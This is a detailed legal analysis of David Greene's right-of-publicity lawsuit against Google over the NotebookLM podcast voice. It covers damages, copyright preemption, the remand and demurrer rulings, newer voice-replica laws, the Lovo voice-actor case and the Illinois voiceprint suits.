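Greene's actual damages could include the fee Google should have paid him, other deals he lost, harm to his reputation, and distress. For the fee, he points to the text-to-speech app Speechify, which signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and the YouTube creator MrBeast before making AI versions of their voices. He says such fees depend on the person's name and brand value, where the company will use the voice, and for how long. Payment can be an upfront sum, royalties, residuals or a mix.

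The Speechify contracts show that a market exists, but Greene does not give a price for any of them. The celebrities also let Speechify use their names, and Speechify's founder said that people come to the app because of an existing relationship with the creator. Google never told users that the male host was Greene, so it got less than a celebrity license would have given it.

The fee Google paid its own actor would be a useful starting point. Greene could argue for more because listeners already knew his voice and because Google made it the default in a product with a very large audience. Suppose the two sides would have agreed on a royalty of one cent per podcast. A million podcasts would then earn him $10,000, or $100,000 at ten cents each. The $750 he wants for each podcast is 7,500 times the ten-cent rate.

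Greene says he rarely lets others exploit his likeness outside his own projects. This makes it harder to prove that he lost licensing income, but it could also raise the price he would have demanded. Tom Waits refused to do commercials, and the jury in his case still awarded $100,000 for the value of his services. Greene also alleges that companies may now avoid licensing his voice because listeners associate it with Google. That part of the claim would be much stronger if he could name a company that turned him down for this reason.

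### Profits from one voice in a bundle

In addition to actual damages, Greene can claim any of Google's profits that are attributable to the unauthorized use and not already counted in those damages. He has to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the use, and Google then has to prove its expenses. This rule favors plaintiffs, but Greene can't simply present Alphabet's total revenue. In the Del Amo case, the plaintiff failed to link the defendants' profits to the photographs and received only the statutory minimum.

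The link is difficult to show for NotebookLM because Google offers a free version and sells expanded access in a $19.99 monthly bundle. An accountant could estimate how much of the price people pay for NotebookLM, how much of that is for Audio Overviews, and how much of that is due to this particular voice:

attributable revenue = bundle revenue × NotebookLM's share × Audio Overviews' share × the voice's share

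In an example with invented shares, one million subscribers pay $19.99 a month for a year, or $239.88 million in total. If NotebookLM accounts for 10% of the bundle's value, Audio Overviews for 30% of NotebookLM's, and the male host voice for 5% of Audio Overviews', the revenue attributable to the voice is about $360,000. If the voice's share is 50% instead of 5%, that revenue is about $3.6 million. Deducting Google's expenses would reduce both figures.

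The voice's share of the profit is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much revenue Google would have lost with another good male voice. Google could test this by giving some users a different default voice and comparing their subscription and cancellation rates with those of other users. If the voice made no difference, the profit attributable to it could be close to zero even if Google had copied Greene, though he could still claim the fee Google should have paid him.

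Juries do not always reason this narrowly. Russell Christoff, a model, sued Nestlé for using his photograph on Taster's Choice coffee labels, with claims that included violation of section 3344, quasi-contract and unjust enrichment. A jury awarded him $330,000 in actual damages and more than $15 million in profits. An appeals court overturned the judgment, and in 2009 the Supreme Court of California sent the case back over whether he had sued in time. The award is therefore no precedent for dividing up profits, but it shows why Google might not want a jury to decide how to divide its own.

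### Punitive damages and legal fees

Greene can seek punitive damages under both publicity claims, but California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Messages showing that Google's staff knew they were copying him and hid it might meet that standard, but an honest mistake about an actor would not.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Waits's jury awarded him a little over five times his compensation for the imitation in punitive damages. At the same ratio, Greene would need about $140 million in compensation to reach $750 million in punitive damages.

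Section 3344 entitles the side that prevails to recover its legal fees from the other, which is a risk for both sides. The common-law claim has no such rule, so if Greene proves that Google told an actor to imitate him, he could win under the common law, lose under the statute, and have to pay his own lawyers. Google could also ask him to pay its fees for the statutory claim, although a judge might decide that neither side had clearly prevailed. After a long case, the fees could easily exceed a reasonable license fee for the voice.

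### Deleting the data and stopping the product

Greene also wants Google to delete data "acquired from or related to" him and immediately stop all products and services that rely on it. Section 3344 previously did not mention injunctions, and the defendant in *Martinez v ZoomInfo Technologies Inc Order Denying MTD* (2022) argued that the plaintiff could not get one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 683* (2025) added them to the statute, effective January 1, 2026, 22 days before Greene sued. If a judge now issues an early order to stop distributing someone's voice, the defendant has two business days to comply unless the order sets a different deadline.

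Google could probably meet that deadline if it only had to switch the default to another voice it already has. Podcasts that users have downloaded would stay on their devices. If Greene's recordings were among the reference clips or the fine-tuning data, Google would also have to delete those files and the model versions it made with them, then fine-tune again with other speakers. That would take longer, but Google already has recordings of professional actors.

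Removing Greene from the general training data would be far more disruptive. Google would have to find his shows in hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, including clips uploaded by other people. Deleting the files would not change a model that had already learned from them, so Google might have to train a new one. Any other product built on the same model would also be "relying upon" the data, so granting Greene's request would stop that product too. That seems out of proportion if his share of the data was tiny and another person's recordings determined how the voice sounds.

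Google should not delete anything yet, in any case. Both sides will need its training files and casting records at trial.

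## Whether copyright law displaces the claims, and what the courts have ruled

Google's broadest defense is that Greene cannot rely on California law. In the Copyright Act of 1976, Congress barred states from giving people rights equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. If Greene's claims are equivalent to copyright claims, he could not sue under section 3344 or the common-law right of publicity, and would be left with federal copyright law, which does not protect voices.

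### Why Google wanted a federal court

Preemption is usually a defense, and Google could have raised it in Santa Clara County. A defendant normally can't move a case to federal court just because it plans to raise a federal defense. Under the "well-pleaded complaint rule", the plaintiff's own complaint has to raise a federal question, so plaintiffs can stay in state court by bringing only state claims. Federal courts also hear some disputes between people from different states, but a company sued in its home state's courts can't move the case on that basis.

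Google therefore needed an exception called complete preemption. A few federal laws displace state law so thoroughly that judges treat certain state claims as federal ones, whatever the plaintiff calls them. In its notice of removal, Google (2026) argued that the Copyright Act is one of these laws. It added that one preempted claim among Greene's four would be enough, since a federal judge can also hear related state claims.

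Whether the Copyright Act has this effect is unsettled. In a footnote to his motion to remand, Greene cited a 2023 decision by a federal judge in Nevada, who noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit had addressed the issue. The Supreme Court had applied complete preemption to only three statutes. Greene did not emphasize this point, and both sides argued mainly about whether his claims fell within copyright.

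Moving the case to federal court could have helped Google. If Greene's claims were really copyright claims, Google could have asked the federal judge to dismiss them, and Greene would have had to plead copyright infringement instead. He would then have needed to own the recordings, and NPR or KCRW may own many of them. He would also generally have had to register a copyright before suing, and Google could have defended its training as fair use. Federal civil juries must normally be unanimous, while nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in California state court.

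Copyright law also treats imitation differently. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from copying it, but not from making a new recording that sounds just like it. Google says it hired an actor. That would not defeat a claim like Bette Midler's, but in a copyright case it could defeat any claim based on the sound of the male host. It would not defeat a claim based on copies of Greene's shows in the training data.

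### The two-part test

The Ninth Circuit uses a two-part test for copyright preemption, and a state claim is preempted only if it meets both parts. First, the claim must concern the subject matter of copyright, which is "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible form, such as a book or a recording. Second, the state right must be equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include copying, adapting, distributing and publicly performing a work. A claim is not preempted if it has an extra element that changes its nature.

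Courts have reached different results when people claimed rights in their own voice or image:

| Case | What the defendant used | Preempted? |
|---|---|---|
| Midler v. Ford (1988) | A hired singer's imitation of Midler | No |
| Fleet v. CBS (1996) | A film in which the plaintiffs had acted | Yes |
| KNB Enterprises v. Matthews (2000) | Photographs of models, displayed without permission | No |
| Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch (2001) | A photograph of surfers, in a clothing catalog | No |
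| Laws v. Sony (2006) | A licensed sample of the plaintiff's own recording | Yes |
| Jules Jordan Video v. 144942 Canada (2010) | Unauthorized copies of an actor's DVDs | Yes |
| Maloney v. T3Media (2017) | Photographs of college athletes, sold as photographs | Yes |

Fleet and KNB are California appeals court decisions, and the others are from the Ninth Circuit. Plaintiffs have tended to lose when they objected to the distribution of a work they appeared in, and to win when the defendant used them to sell something else. The surfers and the college athletes both appeared in photographs taken by other people. Abercrombie put the surfers in a catalog to sell clothes, whereas T3Media sold copies of the athletes' photographs.

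### Copied recordings or a copied identity

Google argued that Greene's case is about copied recordings, and it could cite Greene's own wording in support. In the first paragraph of the complaint, Greene accuses Google of using "stolen copies" to train NotebookLM. As Google pointed out in the notice, he also complains of "a competing product derived from his works" and asks the court to declare "such infringement" willful. These terms are familiar from copyright law, where the right to adapt a work includes the right to make "derivative" works.

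Google's closest precedent is the Laws case. Debra Laws recorded the song "Very Special" and gave her record label the copyright. More than twenty years later, Sony licensed a sample for a Jennifer Lopez song, and Laws sued over the use of her voice. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaces such a claim when a copyrighted recording contains the entire vocal performance at issue. In Google's view, Greene's voice likewise reached NotebookLM only through recordings of his shows.

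Google also argued that preemption could apply even if Greene had no valid copyright, as long as his claim concerned the kind of work that copyright covers. This is a serious argument because copyright law deliberately leaves some parts of a work free for everyone to use, and a state could undo that choice by protecting them. Google could say that the sound of a voice on a recording is one of those parts.

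Greene answered that a voice is not part of a work. In Midler's case, Judge Noonan wrote that a voice "is not copyrightable" because its sounds are not fixed, and called it "more personal than any work of authorship". In the surfers' case, the Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to people whose likeness appears in a copyrighted work. Abercrombie had bought the photograph from the photographer, but the court held that the surfers were suing over the use of their names and likenesses, not over publication of the picture.

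Google argued that the Abercrombie case was different because Abercrombie had named the surfers and offered shirts for sale. Greene replied that Google also used his voice to promote and sell a product, and that Ford had not named Midler either. Greene's argument is stronger on preemption. Naming a person makes it easier for the public to recognize them, but leaving out the name does not turn a claim about identity into one about copying.

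Greene was less convincing in trying to narrow the precedents against him. *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand* (2026) argues that Fleet and Laws only stop plaintiffs from using publicity rights to block someone who holds a valid copyright or license. Google has no license to his shows, so by this argument neither case applies. But the defendants in the Jules Jordan case had no right to distribute the DVDs, and the Ninth Circuit still found the actor's claim preempted. Greene argues more convincingly that the actor complained only about copies of his performances, while Greene complains about an imitation.

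Greene also shortened an important sentence from the athletes' case. According to his motion, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law does not displace a publicity claim that "targets non-consensual use of one's name or likeness". The original sentence continues "on merchandise or in advertising". Google can argue that this rule does not cover Greene's claim, since users mostly hear the male host in podcasts they make themselves. Greene can answer that the voice is part of a commercial product and that Google used it to promote that product. Still, the rule is narrower than his quotation suggests, and the athletes lost, as he acknowledges in a footnote.

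Google called the "uhms" and "aahs" generic filler words and said they were the only facts in the complaint separate from the use of recordings. Greene replied that individual words are rarely distinctive, but that their combination with cadence, tone, pitch and delivery can be. That helps him against preemption because copyright does not protect the way a person hesitates.

### Breyer's ruling

Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Greene in a seven-page order. He wrote that Google had focused on the complaint's allegations about NotebookLM's inputs, but that Greene's claims are "fundamentally about the program's outputs". He found that all four claims rest on Google's alleged use of Greene's voice or identity, and that copying was "merely" a way for Google to carry out that use.

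Breyer accepted Google's point that copyright's subject matter includes some things copyright does not protect. But he held that a claim becomes a copyright claim only if a copyrightable work is the basis of the claim, as the recording was in the Laws case, and not just because the claim involves such a work.

Breyer distinguished *Laws v. Sony* mainly on the ground that a voice, unlike a particular vocal performance, is not "fixed". A recording of *Morning Edition* captures the sentences Greene spoke that morning, but not everything he might ever say in the same voice, so Breyer concluded that no recording can contain the "entirety" of a voice. Sony used part of Laws's recorded performance, while the male host speaks sentences that Greene never recorded.

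Breyer treated imitation by AI like imitation by a person, so it did not matter to him that Midler's imitator was human. Greene had cited a 1992 case on the same point, in which the game-show host Vanna White sued Samsung over an advertisement with a robot that resembled her. The Ninth Circuit said in that case that what matters is whether a company has taken someone's identity, not how.

Because Google failed the first part of the test, Breyer did not reach the second. Greene had argued that his publicity claims have an extra element because he must prove that Google used his identity. But in the Laws case, the Ninth Circuit held that a commercial purpose alone was not enough, because the singer was still complaining about a copied recording. Greene's claim is different if he proves that Google imitated him, since copyright does not give anyone an exclusive right to prevent imitation. He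 would probably have won on the second part too.

Breyer rejected two of Greene's other arguments. Greene argued that Breyer should send the case back without applying the test because the claims were "clearly" not about copyright. Breyer called this argument circular. Greene also asked him to apply judicial estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from contradicting itself, because Google had argued in other lawsuits that an AI model is not itself an infringing copy or adaptation of the works it was trained on. Breyer declined because Greene had raised this only in his reply and because no court had accepted Google's earlier position.

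Google's two positions may be consistent, since it could argue both that a claim belongs under copyright law and that it would fail there. Preemption can leave a plaintiff with no remedy, which is part of why it appeals to defendants.

The rules for removal also favored Greene. Google had to prove that the case belonged in federal court, and Breyer had to resolve any ambiguity in favor of sending it back to state court. His reasoning does not suggest that he found the question close, but a judge considering preemption as an ordinary defense would not have to resolve doubts in Greene's favor.

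### Where the input-output line is unclear

Greene's unfair competition claim incorporates everything else in the complaint, including the allegations that Google copied his recordings. In footnote 6 of the order, Breyer wrote that the claim "would be preempted" to the extent that Greene argues the copying itself was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. But Breyer read the claim as mainly about Google's failure to disclose that it had engineered the male host to imitate Greene.

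Breyer did not dismiss any part of the claim in the footnote, and he had no power to do so once he decided that the case did not belong in his court. But the same reasoning would apply to the other claims if Greene used them to seek payment for copying. If Google's files showed that it trained on 500 hours of his shows, but a jury found that the male host does not sound like him, Greene would have evidence of copying but no use of his identity in the output. His remedy, if any, would probably be a copyright suit.

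The limit also makes it harder to justify Greene's request that Google delete all data "acquired from or related to" him. Google told Breyer that this request sounds like a copyright claim. Greene answered that section 3344 now lets a court order a company to "remove, recall, or otherwise cease" distributing a voice. That wording fits files that produce his voice, such as a reference clip, but it fits less plausibly with recordings in the general training data that have no noticeable effect on how the host sounds.

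Breyer's distinction between inputs and outputs is useful shorthand, but it can't decide every case. Jennifer Lopez's song was also an output, but Laws lost because it contained her own recording. If NotebookLM replayed ten seconds of *Up First*, Google would have a much better preemption argument for that clip than for the host's ordinary speech. Greene conceded in his reply that NotebookLM might contain some memorized snippets of real recordings. He argued that they would probably be too short or too uncreative for copyright, and that even a copyrightable snippet would, like the photograph of the surfers, be a means of using someone's identity.

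Another case he cites gives some support to that argument. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company behind Reface, an app that lets users put their own faces on pictures and videos of celebrities. In 2023 a federal judge in Los Angeles rejected the company's argument that copyright law displaced his claim, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the following year. The app's output was based on existing images of Young, so a publicity claim can survive even when the output includes copyrighted material. Copyright law has less bearing on Greene's claim than on Young's if the male host's voice only resembles his.

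Some claims about inputs also avoid federal court. Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in a California state court in 2025 for collecting its users' posts to train AI models. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, and a judge sent it back. Reddit objected to the taking of the posts, not to what the models wrote, so Breyer's distinction alone would have suggested keeping the case in federal court. But Reddit relied on its user agreement and on the burden that automated collection placed on its servers, and copyright law covers neither. Claims about training can therefore depend on the second part of the test. Greene has no comparable agreement with Google that would give him a claim for copying alone.

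### How each side's argument could hurt it later

Google told Breyer that the case was about copied recordings of Greene, after telling the press that the voice came from a paid actor. The two statements can be consistent, because a defendant can describe what a plaintiff alleges without agreeing that it happened, and Google said in its notice of removal that it was admitting nothing. If the statement about the actor is true, Google's position is that Greene has brought a copyright case based on a false account of how Google made the voice.

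The combination was still awkward because, to get the case into federal court, Google emphasized the allegation it most strongly denies and minimized the allegation of imitation, which its own account of the actor does not rule out. In his motion, Greene treated Google's statement as a concession that copyright "is not at issue". In his reply, he said that hiring an actor made this "an open-and-shut Midler identity case."

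Google denied using Greene's recordings to make the voice, but that does not mean it agrees about what his claims are. Hiring an actor also does not prove deliberate imitation, which Midler had to show.

Greene had accused Google of training on his recordings, but he needed Breyer to treat that accusation as background. His lawyers offered to state in writing that he was not bringing a copyright claim, but Google did not accept. In his reply, Greene wrote that the male host's imitation of his voice is "not based on any specific vocal sample or performance". He also called it irrelevant whether Google had hired a sound-alike actor.

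These statements helped him against preemption but could weaken his claim under section 3344, which on Noonan's reading does not cover imitations. Google could quote his reply against him. Greene's best answer would be that a voice model can learn from many of his recordings without depending on any single one. He can also pursue alternative theories, since a plaintiff need not know before trial which method a defendant used.

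The dispute over early evidence shows how closely the common-law and copyright theories are connected. Google told Breyer that Greene's lawyers had wanted preliminary discovery to find out, among other things, whether it had "infringed his copyright". Greene called the quotation misleading and said he wanted to know whether Google had designed NotebookLM to sound like him or had only copied copyrighted material without that aim. Breyer ruled without any such evidence. If Google's files later show copying but no attempt to imitate Greene, his common-law claim would be much weaker and a copyright claim more attractive.

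Adding that claim to the present lawsuit would let Google move the case back to federal court, because state courts can't hear copyright claims. Greene could instead file a separate federal suit if he owns the copyright in any of the recordings. He generally has three years from an infringement to sue, though courts often count from when the plaintiff discovered it or should have. Greene first heard the male host in the fall of 2024, so he could miss the deadline if he waits for the state case to finish.

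### What Google can still argue in state court

Breyer did not rule on Google's motion to dismiss because he decided that he lacked jurisdiction, so he could not rule on whether Greene had stated a valid claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that he had refused in May to put the motion on hold, so the two sides argued it while still disputing which court should hear the case.

In the motion, Google argued again that copyright law preempts Greene's claims, and added that the claims fail even if it doesn't. Greene's account of the motion mentions *Young v. Greystar*, a 2019 decision by a federal judge in San Diego. The judge dismissed a section 3344 claim over a photograph because the plaintiff, who was not visually identifiable in it, had pleaded too few facts. Google may have cited the case to argue that nobody can identify Greene from the male host either. Greene responded that listeners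 had repeatedly recognized him. Google would have difficulty winning this dispute about evidence at such an early stage.

Google can also raise preemption again in Santa Clara County. Companies generally can't appeal an order that sends a case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, so it usually does not prevent the state judge from considering preemption as an ordinary defense. The judge may find Breyer's reasoning persuasive but is not bound by it.

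The most important precedents would also change. California trial judges must follow the state's appeals courts, which decided Fleet for the defendant and KNB for the plaintiff. KNB limited Fleet to its unusual facts and allowed a claim over photographs that a website had copied. Greene's claim is easier to separate from copyright than the one in KNB, because it concerns a voice speaking new sentences. The Ninth Circuit has since said that it reads Fleet more broadly, and Greene wrote that the Ninth Circuit had no power to "disavow" a state appeals court. He is wrong, because copyright preemption is a question of federal law, but the state judge doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on that question.

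The rock band No Doubt's lawsuit over its avatars in *Band Hero* is an encouraging example for Greene. Activision moved that case to federal court on copyright grounds, but in 2010 a judge sent it back to state court. The band then won an appeals decision there on free speech, which is now one of Greene's best precedents.

### The ruling on Google's demurrer

Google next tried to end the case with a demurrer, but the state judge overruled it, Coats reported on October 29. The ruling came within about three months of the case's return from federal court. Greene has now got further than he did before Breyer, who decided only which court should hear the case. The state judge had to consider whether the facts alleged in the complaint, if true, would amount to a violation of the law.

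When ruling on a demurrer, a California judge accepts the facts alleged in the complaint, however hard they may be to prove, but not the plaintiff's deductions or legal conclusions. Greene's allegation that colleagues recognized his voice counts as a fact. His argument that the podcast voice could not have appeared without his recordings in the training data is closer to a deduction. He does not need that argument for the common-law claim, because he also alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound like him.

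Judges also don't use a demurrer to remove part of a claim. If Greene alleges two ways Google violated section 3344 and only one is legally valid, the whole claim goes forward. The same applies to the unfair competition claim, even if copyright law displaces the part about copying. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that every theory in the complaint is legally valid.

A defense such as preemption succeeds on a demurrer only if the complaint itself shows that it applies, so Google can lose at this stage and still win with the same defense once there is evidence. For example, if Greene could prove only that Google had downloaded his shows, his case would look much more like the copyright dispute that Google described in March. The trial judge can return to the legal questions later, and Google can raise them on appeal after a final judgment. Google could also ask an appeals court to step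 in now, but those courts rarely do so this early.

The court overruled the demurrer without deciding whether the male host sounds like Greene, whether Google used Greene's recordings, why Google chose its actor, whether Greene's voice is distinctive, or whether he has lost money.

The ruling requires Google to file an answer to the complaint, normally within ten days of receiving notice of the decision unless the judge sets another date. If Greene did not swear to the complaint, California's rules allow Google to deny everything in it with a single general statement, without explanation. Google would then list its defenses, which could include preemption, free speech and the independent work of its actor.

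Discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses, is likely to produce more useful information. Google could then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. The actor's recordings and a sworn account of his hiring would be obvious evidence for such a motion. Greene would have to answer with his own evidence, because the judge would no longer assume that the complaint is true.

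## How the same facts would fare under newer voice laws

Greene is suing under California rules that predate software able to clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Lawmakers elsewhere have since written rules that cover synthetic voices. Greene has not sued under any of them. Some would remove obstacles he faces in California, but others would leave the same gaps in his evidence.

Laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or image, concern what the public hears. Voiceprint laws instead cover data that can identify a person by voice, so a company can break one by extracting that data from a recording, even if its product doesn't sound like anyone in particular.

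### How lawmakers define a copied voice

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The law took effect on July 1, 2024. In California, Greene still has to argue that "voice" in section 3344 includes a computer's version of his.

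The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a similar right nationwide. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or appearance. It can be a performance the person never gave, or a real one with its basic character materially changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). As of early December 2026, the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

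New York has two laws on digital replicas, but one covers dead performers and the other covers performers' contracts. The contract law, in force since January 2025, requires that an ordinary person be unable to readily tell the simulation from the real voice, which is a stricter test than Tennessee's. Greene has no contract with Google, and several people who compared the male host with him thought the host's voice was higher. New York protects living people mainly through sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, older provisions that forbid using someone's voice "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade" without written consent.

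### Whether a similar actor's voice counts

The Tennessee and federal definitions depend on whom listeners can identify, regardless of which recordings the company used. Google's statement that it hired an actor would therefore not be a complete answer. If most regular *Morning Edition* listeners named Greene in a blind survey, he would have good evidence that the voice is identifiable as his, without seeing Google's files. But it is unclear how many people must recognize a voice before it is "readily identifiable". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) listed this among the questions courts would have to answer, and also asked whether people could use the ELVIS Act against cover bands and celebrity impersonators.

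A chance resemblance is harder to fit into either definition. "Simulation" suggests somebody was trying to reproduce Greene's voice. If the actor naturally sounds like Greene, the male host is also a representation of the actor, who presumably agreed to it. The NO FAKES Act would give each man the right to authorize replicas of his own voice, but the bill has no rule for two men whose voices are nearly the same. Senators probably did not mean to let Greene veto the actor's license. A judge could avoid that result by asking which man Google set out to represent, which is close to the question of deliberate imitation under California's common law.

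Greene has a useful precedent in Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis's New York case against Christian Dior. The judge applied the same Civil Rights Law and treated a photograph of a look-alike secretary as a picture of Onassis. Greene could argue that a sound-alike's voice also counts as his. But Dior had used the secretary to suggest Onassis, so the case is less helpful if Google never had Greene in mind.

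### What Google would have to know

A state senator's office told JD Supra that the ELVIS Act creates three separate claims. The first covers knowingly using a voice for purposes such as advertising, the second covers making a voice available to the public, and the third covers distributing certain tools. The second and third require the defendant to know that the person did not authorize the use.

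The NO FAKES Act has a similar requirement. Websites that host other people's uploads generally become liable only after they receive a formal notice. Other companies are liable only if they have "actual knowledge" that they are dealing with an unauthorized replica, or if they willfully avoid finding out.

Greene's objection does not settle whether Google had the required knowledge, because Google could honestly believe the voice is the actor's. The rule on willful avoidance would matter if Google's managers received his complaint and deliberately declined to check the casting files. If they checked and found nothing about Greene, he would struggle to prove knowledge under either law.

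New York law is easier on plaintiffs here because they need to prove knowledge only if they want punitive damages. But they normally have just one year after the first publication to sue. Audio Overviews came out about 16 months before Greene filed, so he would have to argue that later podcasts or promotions were new publications.

### Whether Google or its users would be liable

The ELVIS Act's rule on tools covers only technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or image, according to Manatt's *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices*. NotebookLM's main purpose is to help people understand documents. Greene could argue that the male host voice is a tool whose only function is to produce his voice, but Google does not distribute it separately. His better claim would be that Google made his voice available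 to the public.

The NO FAKES Act includes a safe harbor for general-purpose tools. A company would not be liable merely for distributing a product that made a replica, unless the product was mainly designed, useful or marketed for making unauthorized replicas of specific people. Google could argue that its users make the podcasts. That defense makes sense for a cloning program whose users decide whom to copy, but a student who uploads a chemistry chapter to NotebookLM has not asked for a voice like David Greene's. Google chose the voice and made it the default. The safe harbor would also be less useful for demonstrations and promotional videos that Google published itself.

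Damages under the NO FAKES Act could be much greater than under section 3344. The version senators introduced in May, before the committee amended it, would make a company pay at least $25,000 for each work containing an unauthorized replica. If every podcast counted as a work, one million podcasts would cost Google at least $25 billion, whereas a California court would probably award Greene the $750 minimum only once. But that version would apply only to conduct after the bill became law, so it would not cover the podcasts Greene has complained about so far. It would also leave his existing California claims in place.

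### The two voice actors who sued Lovo

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is the closest decided case about a cloned speaking voice. Oetken (2025), a federal judge in New York, had to assume in *Opinion and Order* that the two actors' allegations were true, because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case before either side proved anything.

Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman are professional voice actors who found work through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In October 2019, a user called "tomlsg" hired Sage to read what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements. He told her that the recordings were for internal use only and paid her $400. The actors allege that he was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo, which sells synthetic narration. In May 2020, a Lovo employee using an anonymous account hired Lehrman for $1,200. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the recordings would be used only for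 the stated research project, and the employee gave it.

The actors discovered the clones when they heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* whose synthetic narrator sounded like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and that Lovo played Sage's real recordings beside the clone when it pitched to investors. After their lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo acknowledged that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, but called its use "fully permissioned". It said the voices sold poorly and that it had removed them, which the actors dispute. The actors sued in May 2024.

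In July 2025, Oetken allowed the contract claims to proceed. Lovo had argued that the Fiverr messages were not a valid written agreement, partly because its representatives had used screen names. Oetken found that the messages covered the recordings, their price and the limits on their use, and that a screen name could serve as a signature. He added that if neither the messages nor Fiverr's terms were binding, Lovo "would essentially have stolen" the recordings.

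Oetken dismissed the trademark claims because a trademark identifies the source of a product or service, whereas a voice actor's voice is largely the service itself. He saw no reason to exclude voices from trademark law altogether, and he did not require the actors to be celebrities. He considered New York's Civil Rights Law a better fit because it protects a person's identity. He let the claims over the cloned voices proceed under sections 50 and 51 of that law, along with the claims under the state's consumer protection law.

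Copyright law was less useful to the actors because it allows sound-alike recordings. One copyright claim survived, and Oetken let the actors rewrite another, according to *Voice Actors Can Pursue Some Claims Over AI Voiceovers, US Court Says* (2025), a summary by the actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen. The ruling did not establish that Lovo broke the law. Greene's lawyers later cited it in their motion to remand.

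Greene's allegations resemble the actors'. Friends and colleagues recognized the voice, the company allegedly made it the default, and the company used it to promote its product. But Lehrman and Sage knew which recordings Lovo had used, when it obtained them and what it had promised. Lovo admitted making the voices from those recordings, so the main dispute was whether it had permission. Greene cannot identify any recording that Google used, and Google says the voice came from somebody else.

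If Google's files contained a reference clip of Greene, his position would be close to Lehrman's, though he would have no contract to enforce. If the files showed that Google had hired an imitator, Bette Midler's case would help him much more than the Lovo ruling.

### Voiceprints and the Illinois lawsuits

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a company must give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a person's voiceprint. The legislature passed the law in 2008 but did not define "voiceprint". The compliance company Kaamel points out in *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* that the law also does not specify when ordinary processing of a recording becomes voiceprint collection.

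On May 11, 2026, seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google in federal court. Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026) records that they also sued Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs. The first plaintiff is Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster with a five-decade career. Their law firm's *Google BIPA Complaint* (Loevy & Loevy, 2026) lists NotebookLM's Audio Overviews among the products Google allegedly built with their voices.

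The plaintiffs rely on the same AudioLM research as Greene. They argue that Google extracted voiceprints when its SoundStream software turned recordings into acoustic tokens, and that training then stored those voiceprints in the model. The first claim is plausible, since the tokens from a short clip were enough to identify most speakers in Google's tests. The second is weaker, because AudioLM could also reproduce voices that weren't in its training data.

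A better argument might concern how Google prepared its data. To train a model on conversations, developers need to know who is speaking when, and software often identifies the speakers by computing speaker embeddings. These embeddings are closer to what a bank uses to recognize a customer by voice. Google's files would show whether it used such software and whether it kept the results.

The plaintiffs also point out that Google makes customers record a statement of consent before they clone a voice with its Custom Voice products. This is good evidence that Google understands why consent matters for cloning. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, in which a model learns from many speakers and the developer may not intend to reproduce any of them.

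In late July, Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the suits, MediaPost reported. Google argued that publicly available recordings are not necessarily in its training data, and that natural-sounding speech does not prove it made voiceprints, according to Kaamel. It also argued that nobody had alleged its AI voices were recognizable as any of the plaintiffs. Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026) adds that Google told the judge it trains on licensed YouTube content. A license from a video's uploader would not necessarily include a release from the person speaking in it. Meta argued that the plaintiffs had no facts showing it had used their recordings.

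In a separate suit brought by musicians, Google (2026) argued in June that the plaintiffs had not shown that it extracted voiceprints or that its data could identify them.

BIPA concerns the data a company collects, so Google's point about recognizable voices is not a complete defense to the BIPA claims. The point matters more to the plaintiffs' separate claim under Illinois's right of publicity law. Google says the plaintiffs do not allege that their voices are recognizable in the product, but Greene can allege this because people who know him heard him in it.

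As of early December, neither judge appears to have ruled on the motions. Meta won a different voiceprint case in September, when a judge found that a California user had authorized the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). That ruling should not help much against narrators who gave no such authorization.

*Delgado v. Meta* is more encouraging for the plaintiffs. In May, a federal judge in California refused to end that BIPA case before trial. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, concluded that companies face a real risk if their voice data could identify someone, even if they never use it that way. But the *Delgado* plaintiff had spoken through Facebook and Messenger, so she knew Meta had received her speech.

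Greene probably could not sue under BIPA unless enough of the relevant conduct took place in Illinois. His evidence would also be a poor fit, because it concerns how the male host sounds, not whether Google made voiceprints. The company that tested the voices for him computed speaker embeddings of Gene Demby, A. Martinez and other hosts, which is closer to making voiceprints than anything he has shown Google did. The Illinois suits could still help him, because the plaintiffs want a court to make Google identify the sources of its voice training data. That list could show whether the data included his programs.

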